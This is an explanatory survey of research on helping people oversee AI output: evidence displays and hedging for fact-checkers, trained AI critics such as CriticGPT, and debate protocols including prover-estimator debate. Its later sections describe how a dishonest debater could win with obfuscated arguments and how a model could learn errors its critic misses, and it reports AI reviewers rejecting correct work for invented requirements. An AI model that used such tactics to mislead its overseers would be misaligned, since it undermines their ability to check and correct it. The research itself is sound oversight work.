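A rater who sees the AI's verdict can copy it, and seeing the AI's reasoning makes copying feel justified. But the reasoning usually supports the verdict whether the verdict is right or wrong. If the assistant had mixed up the two vitamin C figures and concluded that strawberries supply too little, its reasoning would have repeated the mistake. A rater who saw only the quotations could still have compared 58.8 with 40 and reached the right answer.

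This also made the experiment a fairly easy test of evidence. Jain and colleagues sorted the sentences by whether the verdict was right, and they acknowledge that the evidence behind a wrong verdict may still have been sound. A program also checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word. The results therefore don't show whether people would notice that an AI had chosen genuine quotations but left out the one that mattered. Si and colleagues found that people who relied on Wikipedia paragraphs did much worse when the paragraphs lacked some of the necessary facts.

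Explanations can work when they are easier to check than the answer, like the route drawn on the maze. Written reasoning about facts is rarely that easy to check, because the reader has to consult the sources to know whether it is true. The main exception is reasoning that contradicts itself. In Si's experiment, contradictions were the most common reason people rejected a wrong explanation, at about 41% of cases. In one case, ChatGPT called a claim false and then gave facts that confirmed it.

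But evidence takes more time. Every form of assistance slowed Jain's raters down, and search results and quotations slowed them more than several others did. Someone with expertise but little time might reasonably prefer a verdict.

The best display also depends on how often the AI is right. In the table above, showing everything beat showing evidence alone by about 7 points where the AI was right and lost by about 19 where it was wrong. If people reacted the same way to other sentences, showing everything would give higher average accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Jain and colleagues did find that some fuller displays beat evidence alone on sentences where the AI was more confident. If the AI were right 90% of the time, showing everything would give an average accuracy of 82%, compared with 78% for evidence alone, but raters would catch only 45% of the AI's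 errors instead of 64%. A company that chose its display by average accuracy could therefore choose one that lets more errors through.

### When raters have had practice

A third wave of experiments used the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience of this and similar tasks. Each of the four groups had about 471 people. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters scored 74.1%, slightly more than raters with evidence had scored in the second wave. Showing raters evidence no longer made a significant difference. Raters who saw the full output, with verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than unaided raters.

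Perhaps practised raters had learned to find good evidence themselves, so the assistant added little except mistakes. Practice may not have been the cause, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to get more of it. Better raters may just have been more likely to come back. Either way, the comparison between displays shows that help suited to one group of raters can be useless or harmful to a more skilled one.

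A company could test a fixed display carefully on new raters and still find months later that it was making their work worse. To detect this, the company would have to keep some raters unaided for comparison and retest as the raters and the AI changed. These comparisons require reference answers, which Jain and colleagues expect to become harder to obtain as AI improves. They also looked at varying the display with the AI's confidence, but this did no better than a single display. A simpler option might be to show evidence to new raters and let experienced ones work without it.

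### Links to sources

Ordinary users mostly see evidence as links below a chatbot's answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Participants saw some right and some wrong answers from a fictional AI. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation, with three links, or with both.

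| Shown with the answer | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

The scores in the last column are low partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong on their own. Links helped whether the AI was right or wrong, while an explanation helped only when it was right. When the AI was wrong, adding an explanation to the evidence removed most of the evidence's benefit, as in Si's experiment. Even with links alone, people accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

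One likely reason is that participants opened a link only about a quarter of the time. Links still made them more confident. When the AI was wrong, their average confidence in their own answer rose from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants said an answer seemed more credible just because it had sources. The links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages, so people who opened them usually found something useful. A chatbot that attaches irrelevant links could seem just as credible without helping anyone catch its mistakes. Showing the relevant quotation next to the answer, as Jain's assistant did, at least lets people read it without opening a link.

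Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on explanations that contradicted themselves. Theta's wrong answer about Brazil was "yes", but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. A tool that pointed out contradictions might help people who would otherwise miss them, but it wouldn't help with wrong explanations that don't contradict themselves.

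### Hedged wording and highlighted doubt

An AI can also say when it is unsure. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people yes-or-no medical questions and let them all search the internet. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right exactly half the time. For some of these participants, half the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for others, half began with an impersonal one such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

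Participants were right 63.9% of the time when the AI never hedged and 72.8% when it hedged in the first person. With impersonal hedges they were right 67.9% of the time, not significantly better than with no hedges. People who had no AI scored 74.2% and finished sooner. Nearly all of them did their own searches, while only about a fifth of those with the unhedged AI did.

First-person hedges seem to have helped by making people warier of the system as a whole. The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so people couldn't use an "I'm not sure" to judge whether that answer was right, and accuracy in the first-person group was almost the same on hedged and unhedged answers. This general wariness is useful when the system is wrong half the time, but it could do more harm than good with an AI that is right 95% of the time. People who saw first-person hedges were also less inclined to use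 the system again, which gives a company a reason to avoid such hedges.

Small changes in an AI's wording can greatly affect how much people trust its answers. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I am sure it's". This influence helps people only if the AI's phrases match how often it is right. In their medical paper, Kim and colleagues report that research up to 2024 found language models' expressions of certainty to be poorly calibrated.

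A system can highlight the parts of an answer it is least sure of, rather than hedging the whole answer, so that a hurried reader knows where to look. Researchers have tried this in search and in tools that complete computer code. The two papers led by Kim describe the results as promising but mixed, with some kinds of uncertainty information helping and others not. One difficulty in deciding what to highlight is that the most readily available number is the probability that the model would write a particular word, which differs from the probability that the statement is true. A model might give "began" and "started" similar probabilities in a correct sentence, or give a high probability to a false date.

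### Answering or coaching

An assistant could also ask the checker questions instead of giving answers, so that she might learn to find errors herself. An MIT Media Lab study has become the best-known evidence for this idea, though the study was not designed to test it.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake, discussed them with a chatbot based on GPT-4o, and judged them again. The chatbot argued for the correct answer, using web searches and clues in the pictures. Participants then judged new items without the chatbot.

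Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by 21 percentage points on average. On the new items that followed, participants did 15.3 points worse in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they missed more fakes. On the items they judged at the start of each session, before using the chatbot, they did only 6.8 points worse, which could have been chance. This suggests that some of the larger drop came from tiredness or from having just relied on the AI, and that people partly recovered between sessions.

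The study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so we can't tell how much of the decline the chatbot caused. Jain's raters also did fact-checking tasks, some of them with AI help, but they got better over time. The study also left out the news items that the chatbot got wrong, so participants were learning to rely on an assistant that had been right about every item in testing. That is reasonable as long as they still have the assistant.

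In MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*, Danry says that AIs that "tell" are more likely to foster reliance, while those that "ask" are better at helping people learn. The study did not compare the two directly, because every participant used the same persuasive chatbot. Researchers compared the conversations afterwards and found that guiding questions were associated with slightly lower accuracy on fake items during the discussion (a correlation of −0.18) and higher accuracy on new fakes afterwards (0.29). The second correlation was barely statistically significant, and the researchers had sorted the conversations by 21 strategies, so one or two such results could easily arise by chance. Guiding questions were also strongly associated with accuracy before the chatbot gave any help (0.46), so people who were already good at spotting fakes may have drawn more questions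 from it. To find out whether asking questions helps people learn, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks, one that answers, or no chatbot, and then test them all without AI.

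## Does it help to have another AI point out the flaws?

A second AI can act as a critic, pointing out possible flaws in the first AI's output and leaving the final judgment to the person checking it. In experiments, people found more flaws with a critic's help. But critics also report flaws that don't exist, and the checker has to recognise those.

### Confirming a flaw instead of searching for one

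This function should open a file only if it is inside the folder `/safedir`. It is based on a program that ChatGPT wrote.

```python
def open_safe_file(path):
    full_path = os.path.abspath(path)
    if not full_path.startswith("/safedir"):
        raise PermissionError("not allowed")
    return open(full_path)
```

The function works out the file's full path and refuses any path that doesn't start with "/safedir". A hurried reader would probably approve it. If a critic points out that "/safedir-private/passwords.txt" also starts with "/safedir" but is in a different folder, even a reader who can't program can confirm this by comparing the two paths. Without the critic, the reader would have had to think of similar folder names, among everything else that might go wrong.

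This advantage applies mainly to real flaws. One example can prove that a flaw exists, but dismissing an invented flaw may take knowledge that the checker lacks. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) show CriticGPT, a critic they trained at OpenAI, spotting the folder problem in the original program. They also show it making two complaints about a short encryption program, at least one of which it had invented. A reader who doesn't know the encryption library can't easily tell whether either complaint is real.

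### Critics that imitate people

The simplest way to train a critic is to have it imitate critiques written by people. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model this way to critique summaries. They then asked people to list the flaws in summaries of texts roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques.

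Some of the summaries contained a flaw that the writer had deliberately made hard to notice. People found these flaws 45% of the time with the AI's critiques and 27% of the time without them. People who had the AI's critiques didn't take noticeably longer, and the critiques they submitted themselves were about as reliable. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of those submissions valid, compared with 73% for people working alone.

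But most of the extra flaws that people found were minor. The task was also fairly easy, taking about ten minutes at most, so it provides little evidence about work that people can't judge unaided.

### Training on planted bugs and human ratings

A critic that imitates people will rarely point out something that a person would have missed. McAleese and colleagues therefore trained CriticGPT by reinforcement learning on people's ratings of its critiques:

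1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug. The contractor also checks that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
2. The contractor ranks several critiques of the program.
3. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

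Planting the bugs matters because someone rating a critique of an ordinary program may not know what the critique missed. Raters agreed with each other more when they had a known bug to look for, and critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors who reported a median of five years' experience with Python and typically spent about 50 minutes on a review. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On programs with errors that ChatGPT had made itself, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the contractors' 63% of the time. Those errors were probably easier than average to find, because people had already caught all of them once.

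Other contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, but contained more invented problems. Compared with CriticGPT's own critiques, theirs were no more thorough but contained fewer invented problems. The contractors seem to have helped mainly by deleting bad comments, since they seldom added new ones.

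OpenAI also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that one rater had called flawless. When the critic flagged a problem, raters who saw its critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Second raters working without critiques did so 6% of the time. The comparison is biased in the critic's favour, because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some raters may have believed a problem the critic invented.

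An early version of the critic made no significant difference in a test closer to what a checker has to do. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running either. The researchers suspect this was because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve such problems, while the critic had only one attempt to find the flaw. They did not train a model on ratings from people with a critic, so we don't know whether the extra bugs caught would have produced a better model.

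### Rewarding a correct revision

A cheaper way to train a critic than collecting human ratings is to have the author model revise its answer after reading the critique, and reward the critic if the new answer is right. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on school maths problems and found that the critic became too cautious. The author model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but didn't fix many more wrong answers. When fixing a wrong answer earned the largest reward, the critic became too aggressive, and the author model also changed right answers to wrong ones.

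Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. The first rewarded it for correctly judging whether an answer is right, and the second also rewarded it for successful revisions. For a model with seven billion parameters, they report gains of 9.02% on the kinds of tasks in the training data and 5.70% on other tasks.

This method needs problems with known answers. It also rewards critiques that help a model, which may not be the ones that help a person. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a stronger model can improve its answer after a weaker one suggests, for example, that the reasoning is incomplete. On 60 competition maths problems, the stronger model's score rose from 43 to 45 with such critiques, a difference that could easily be chance. A person told only that the reasoning is incomplete would have nothing specific to check.

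### Missed flaws and invented flaws

A critic that lists more problems will usually find more real ones but also invent more. McAleese and colleagues could shift the balance between the two by making CriticGPT's critiques longer or shorter, but they didn't know which balance would help raters most. A second critic could also argue against the first, as in debate.

To measure both kinds of error, researchers need flawed and correct outputs with reliable labels. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) collected 114 pairs of chip-design modules, one correct and one buggy, and showed each module separately to 12 AI reviewers. Overall, the reviewers rejected correct modules 5.5 times as often as they missed bugs. In these wrong rejections, they sometimes misapplied rules of the design language or invented requirements that weren't in the specification.

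The next table applies the error rates of three reviewers to 100 modules, assuming that 10 of them contain a bug.

| Reviewer | Bugs caught (of 10) | Correct modules rejected (of 90) | Share of rejections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 9.7 | 1.6 | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10 | 11.9 | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.8 | 52.9 | 16% |

The three catch almost the same number of bugs. But someone using GPT-4.1 would have to look into more than 60 rejections to find ten bugs, and would probably soon stop taking the rejections seriously.

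False alarms become a bigger problem as the author improves. As before, let *p* be the share of outputs that are right and *c* the catch rate, here the critic's own. Let *f* be the share of correct outputs that the critic rejects. Then

share of rejections that are right = (1 − *p*) × *c* / [(1 − *p*) × *c* + *p* × *f*]

If only one module in 100 had a bug, the share would drop from 86% to 35% for Claude Haiku 5.5, and from 46% to 7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

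In another test, AI reviewers had the opposite problem and missed many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 changes that AI agents had made to Django, a web framework. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. Claude Haiku 5.5, which missed only 3.5% of the chip bugs, accepted 78% of the wrong changes at its low effort setting and 51% at its high one. Claude Opus 5.5 had the best result but still accepted 45%. The models rarely raised false alarms, rejecting correct changes in only 27 of 315 reviews.

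The difference is probably partly because the usual tests had already removed the easier errors. The stricter standard may also have been too strict, because in 32 of the 55 cases the original request may not have required the behaviour that the change failed to deliver. In any case, a critic's catch rate on one set of errors is a poor predictor of its rate on another.

Planted errors can be misleading for the same reason. On the 42 chip designs for which Mahmud had both real and planted bugs, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, each of which a program had made with one small change. In the CriticGPT study, planted bugs were harder for people to find than natural ones, probably because contractors had designed them to be subtle.

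### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A model may be able to recognize a bad answer without being able to explain the flaw in a way that a person can check. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two summaries and comparing two methods of choosing the better one. The first method used the model's own rating of whether each summary was flawed. The second used its critiques, with people judging how serious the flaws were. Choosing by the ratings gave better summaries, so the model had some information that its critiques left out. The gap was no smaller for larger models.

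Some of that information might not be useful to a checker. For example, the researchers suggest that the model may have recognised the style of writers who often made mistakes. On addition problems, the gap was reversed, and critiques did better than ratings.

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell correct solutions from flawed ones and name the error, using long solutions in fields such as medicine, science and programming. Experts marked each solution as correct or flawed and, for most of the flawed ones, identified the error. A second model decides whether the tested model's description of the error matches the expert's. On science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at telling correct solutions from flawed ones, but worse at naming the error. On difficult medical questions, the best model named the error in 80% of flawed solutions,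 compared with 34% for a single clinician. Newer models would probably do even better.

The hardest items were arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified the flaw in 40% of them, while human experts identified it in 26%. The experts often disagreed, so some of these items may have been ambiguous.

A critic can reject a flawed output for a false reason. Mahmud found that 94% of AI reviewers' correct rejections named the real defect, but the weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the buggy modules and correctly explained the defect in only 41%. A careful checker might look into a false explanation, find nothing wrong and approve the buggy module.

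Some of Mahmud's reviewers also gave a verdict and then reasoned to the opposite one. Asking for step-by-step reasoning before the verdict raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86%, mostly by reducing false rejections. Explanations don't always improve verdicts, though. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), reviewers missed 1.0% of buggy programs when they gave only a verdict and 0.8% when they also explained the problem and proposed a fix. The main benefit was giving developers an explanation to check and a fix to test.

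### Shared blind spots

An AI critic is likely to miss an error that it would have made itself, and asking it again rarely helps. Mahmud asked three models to judge each module five times. A model's five verdicts all agreed in 93–94% of cases, and using the majority verdict did not improve accuracy.

Different models also make many of the same mistakes. Given their individual error rates, at least half of the 12 reviewers would be wrong on about 6 of the 114 pairs if their errors were unrelated, but at least half were wrong on 22. Most of these errors were false alarms, so a second AI's agreement is weaker evidence of a flaw than it seems. A majority vote of three models from different companies was right 97.4% of the time, no better than the best single model.

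A critic from a different model family can still help. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had a second model read the first model's answers to exam questions and measured how improbable it rated the words. When a wrong answer was compared with a right one, the second model rated the wrong one as more improbable 73% of the time on average, compared with 59% for a ranking based on the first model's own uncertainty and 50% for guessing. How much stronger the second model was made no clear difference, which suggests that being different mattered more. The models were small, with at most eight billion parameters, and they weren't trying to mislead anyone. Training could also teach a model to make the errors that its critic misses.

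### Developers who work with AI reviewers

Many programmers now get AI comments on their pull requests (proposed changes to a program). In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests that had introduced a known bug. The best reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, named the bug in its top five comments 71.9% of the time, compared with 47.7% for a model from five months earlier. The best reviewer also caught 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after accepting the change. Reviewers did much worse on a company's private code, where finding a bug more often required knowledge of the rest of the project. The test measured only whether reviewers found the known bug, so it doesn't show how many of their other comments were false alarms.

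Evidence on what people do with the comments is less encouraging. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which AI-written reviews increased the number of minor problems that expert developers found, but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) cites another in which developers resolved 73.8% of automated comments but pull requests took longer to close. AI reviewers have improved quickly, so newer ones might do better.

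Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by AI reviewers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Developers marked 72.9% of Copilot's comments as resolved, 67.2% of Cursor's and 54.8% of Codex's. Only about 7% of the unresolved comments received a reply. In a sample of 470 unresolved comments with replies, developers most often said they had accepted the suggestion anyway (114 cases) or that the code was intentional (112). In 67 cases, they said the AI was wrong.

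These figures don't measure how many bugs developers fixed. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that closing a discussion doesn't prove that anyone repaired the flaw. The best predictor of whether developers would resolve a comment was a suggested edit that they could apply directly on GitHub, and some may have accepted edits because doing so was easy.

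Developers complain more about the content of AI code review comments than about the difficulty of checking them. In the survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 54% said that AI comments were incomplete at least half the time. The figure was 53% for comments that were too long or complex, and 28% for comments that were hard or slow to verify.

Meanwhile, people are commenting less on each other's code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that, in open-source AI projects, the number of comments human reviewers wrote per line had fallen by June 2026 to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for other changes. AI reviewers may not be the cause, since the typical regular contributor was also submitting almost three times as much code.

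## How can a debate between AIs spare the judge from reading everything?

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. In theory, the judge can settle a dispute about a very long calculation by checking one small step, provided the AIs can find each other's mistakes. If they can't, the judge has to check more, and some correct arguments can no longer win.

### The debate game

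A checker who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell a critic's real complaints from its invented ones. Debate lets the other AI answer the complaint, then lets the critic reply, and so on until the judge can see who is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game:

1. Two AIs see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
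3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge decides which AI gave the most useful true information.
5. One AI's win is the other's loss, and training pushes both to win.

After training, users could skip the debate and just read the answer.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that his passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins.

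The debaters never compared the beaches or the weather. A full case for either answer would cover every point and counterpoint, but the debate followed only one line of argument, chosen by opponents who each had a reason to pick the strongest. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to an amateur watching a game of Go, who can't evaluate a professional's moves but can see who wins.

Debate depends on the premise that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, telling the truth should be an AI's best way to win. Heckett (2025) argues in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* that the side that is right will generally have more and better arguments, which is a reason to expect the premise to hold. Irving and colleagues say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

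"AI safety via debate" reports a small test in which the judge was a computer program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters took turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. With six pixels, the judge was right 59.4% of the time without a debate and 88.9% with one. But for that result the lying debater had to name its false digit at the start, and it did much better when it could change its answer. The debaters also couldn't lie about a pixel, and debate always needs some facts like these that the judge can trust.

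### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the question is what these eight numbers add up to:

14, 9, 23, 7, 31, 12, 5, 18

The answer is 119, but Alice claims 129 and Bob disputes it.

1. Alice has to give a total for each half. She says 53 for the first four numbers and 76 for the last four. The judge checks that 53 + 76 = 129. Bob disputes the 76.
2. Alice splits the last four numbers into 31 and 12, which she says make 43, and 5 and 18, which she says make 33. The judge checks that 43 + 33 = 76. Bob disputes the 33.
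3. The judge adds 5 and 18, gets 23, and rules for Bob.

If a total is wrong, at least one of its halves must be wrong too, so Alice can move her error between the halves but can't get rid of it. If she had given the true totals, Bob would have lost no matter which half he disputed.

The judge did three additions instead of seven. For 1,048,576 numbers, the judge would do 20 instead of 1,048,575, because doubling the list adds only one round. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a very large number. The judge does one addition or subtraction per round, then tests whether a single number is prime.

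Disputes about software can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI writes a large change to a company's program and another claims that a function in it returns the wrong value. The first AI traces the function step by step. The second disputes one step, which uses a library of existing code, and the dispute comes down to which version of the library the company has installed. The judge can look that up without reading the rest of the code.

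Narrowing might also help a judge who lacks expertise. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and the debate narrows to whether one statement follows from three others. The judge might be able to see that it does without knowing what the technical words mean. Because Alice said this was the first mistake, she can't move on to another one. Irving and colleagues expected readers to be uneasy about this example, and they didn't know whether people could make such judgements reliably.

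### How little the judge can read

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) worked out how little of a debate the judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, whichever debater is lying. The bits can come from the question or the debaters' messages.

Their main technique replaces the rounds of halving with a single challenge. Alice writes out the whole calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one step that is wrong. They describe the calculation as a circuit made of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces a 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If the circuit has *s* gates, the judge reads:

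- log₂(*s*) bits of Bob's message, which say which gate he disputes
- 1 bit for the output that Alice claims for that gate
- 2 bits for the gate's inputs

So the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. Thirty bits are enough to pick out any one of a billion gates, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. The judge can therefore settle a dispute about a billion-gate calculation by reading 33 bits instead of the billion or so that Alice wrote.

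If the answer depends on all *n* bits of the question, the judge must read at least log₂(*n*) bits, or about 20 for a million-bit question. This is because a judge who reads *b* bits, choosing each one based on the bits before, can look at fewer than 2ᵇ different places across all possible debates. If the answer depends on a bit of the question that isn't in any of those places, the judge will sometimes be wrong. Picking places at random reduces this minimum by at most about three bits, even if the judge may be wrong a third of the time.

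Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that a judge who reads around 20 bits can settle a million-bit question, however complex the calculation is. That seems too strong, because 20 is the minimum. The number of bits they can guarantee is enough grows with the size of the circuit that does the calculation. For a trillion gates it is 43, which is still very little to read.

The main theorem concerns a class of problems called PSPACE/poly, which are roughly those a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time, given a hint that depends only on the question's length. According to the theorem, these are exactly the problems that a debate can settle when the amount the judge reads grows in proportion to the logarithm of the question's length. In other words, if a debate of reasonable length can settle a problem at all, the judge can read almost none of the debate and still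 decide correctly.

### What the theory assumes

The theory saves the judge's time but not the AIs'. Alice may have to write a message as long as the calculation, and Bob has to find the error in it. The proofs assume that both have unlimited computing power.

They also assume that everyone agrees on the exact calculation that gives the right answer. No such calculation exists for the tenant's legal summary. A person also can't judge a real argument from 33 bits, since even one disputed sentence usually needs some context.

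When the judge is human, the most important assumption is that they answer the last question correctly. If the judge had added 5 and 18 wrongly, the narrowing would have been wasted. If the last question in a debate were as hard as the single sentences in Jain's fact-checking experiment, about a quarter of the verdicts would be wrong, even if both AIs argued perfectly.

Irving and colleagues worried that a debate that follows one line of argument may not change people's minds, because people tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. They suggested using several judges, or finding out which people judge well and on which questions. They also pointed out that many conclusions depend on weighing several pieces of evidence, which is hard to reduce to one disputed point.

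A few wrong verdicts can do disproportionate damage if AIs learn from them. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that learn the right answers only from a judge's verdicts. For any whole number *d* above 1, the paper constructs a problem on which the best learner makes at most *d* mistakes if every verdict is right. If *k* verdicts are wrong, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. When a learner is shown answers directly instead of verdicts, *k* wrong answers cause only about *k* extra mistakes in the long run. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much damage a typical error does.

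### Obfuscated arguments

Bob could find Alice's error in the sum because he could add up each half himself. Now suppose Alice claims that a number hundreds of digits long is prime, when it is really the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong, because there are fast tests for whether a number is prime. But these tests don't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer, so Bob can only guess which range to dispute. If Alice divides the range he picks into ten, and then does the same with his next pick, he has about one chance in 1,000 of picking the right range all three times.

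In an obfuscated argument, both AIs may know that there is an error, but neither can find it. The judge can't simply side with the AI that says there must be an error somewhere, because a dishonest AI could say the same about a long argument that is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues (2025) note that the problem also appeared in earlier experiments in which people debated physics questions, although nobody had set out to create it.

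The problem arises when the full argument is too long even for the AIs to write out, so Bob must choose which part to dispute before he has seen what is in it. If Alice writes out every step, as she did with the billion gates, Bob can check them one after another. An earlier protocol avoided obfuscation by making the debaters write out everything, but then an AI that writes software would have to explain in detail why every piece of its code works, in case someone asked.

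### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different solution, in which Bob no longer has to find the error:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until it is simple enough for a human to judge.

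Alice gains points if she is right about whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and loses points if she is wrong. The larger Bob's error, the more points are at stake. Bob's score is the reverse of hers. In the last round, the human's verdict shows how far off Bob was. In earlier rounds, his probability for a claim is compared with the probabilities he then gives for its parts.

Suppose Alice offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI knows which. Bob can say that each is 90% likely to be true. Alice will probably pick a true one, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she does the same in the next round, his estimate is off by about one point. She therefore gains almost nothing from an obfuscated argument, even though Bob never finds the false subclaim.

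An honest Alice can still win. If Bob gives low probabilities to subclaims that she knows are true, she picks the one he has most underestimated. Eventually, either his own later estimates or the human's verdict will contradict him. Later rounds are worth more points, so what she gains then makes up for any earlier losses.

For this to work, an honest Alice must know whether each subclaim she makes is true. Her argument must also be *stable*, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. More precisely, if each subclaim has a probability of at most *ε* of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most *ρ* × *ε*, where *ρ* is a small number.

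If two-thirds of all studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those positive studies would have to be flawed to overturn the majority, so *ρ* is 4. A proof that needs all of its 100 steps has a *ρ* of 100. If one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, the proof fails even though each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong.

Alice will usually lose if her argument is unstable, even when it is correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safer way to fail, because a false argument still can't win. They suggest using computer-checked proofs for mathematical claims and reserving this protocol for fuzzier ones.

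The protocol has other limits:

- It guarantees honest answers on most questions, not on each one.
- Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so training has to let Bob adapt to her, which is harder than training towards a strategy that always works.
- Bob may need much more computing power if Alice makes many subclaims at once. For *q* subclaims, the proof's limit on his effort includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 32,768 for five subclaims and over a billion for ten.

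An early version of the theorem defined stability wrongly, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the error.

### Rejecting arguments that are too fragile

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) handles the same kinds of problems with simpler rules. After Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true, Bob can object that her argument is too sensitive to errors. If he is right, she loses immediately. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, with odds calculated from the structure of her argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

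Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on some question support her, and she counts 66. If she is wrong about the majority, at least 17 of those 66 don't support her, so checking one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a mistake. If she counts only 50, a single mistake would overturn the majority. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, so he can object instead of checking them.

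If every argument in the debate is like the one with 66 papers, and there are three levels of subclaims, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance (4 × 4 × 4) of following the error to the bottom. Running the debate 200 times would catch a false claim about 96% of the time. A human would have to judge 200 small questions instead of the 970,299 at the bottom of the full argument. This is much more work than reading 33 bits, but it doesn't depend on Bob knowing where the error is.

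This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. It works on each question rather than on average, and honesty is each AI's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that, for each particular argument, no other protocol would work with far fewer human verdicts unless it used some knowledge of how people reach them.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate assumes two equally capable AIs, one of which is honest. They design protocols in which a single AI proves its result to a judge, who spot-checks a few of the human judgements behind it. Some of these protocols work when the result would stay the same even if a small share of those judgements were wrong.

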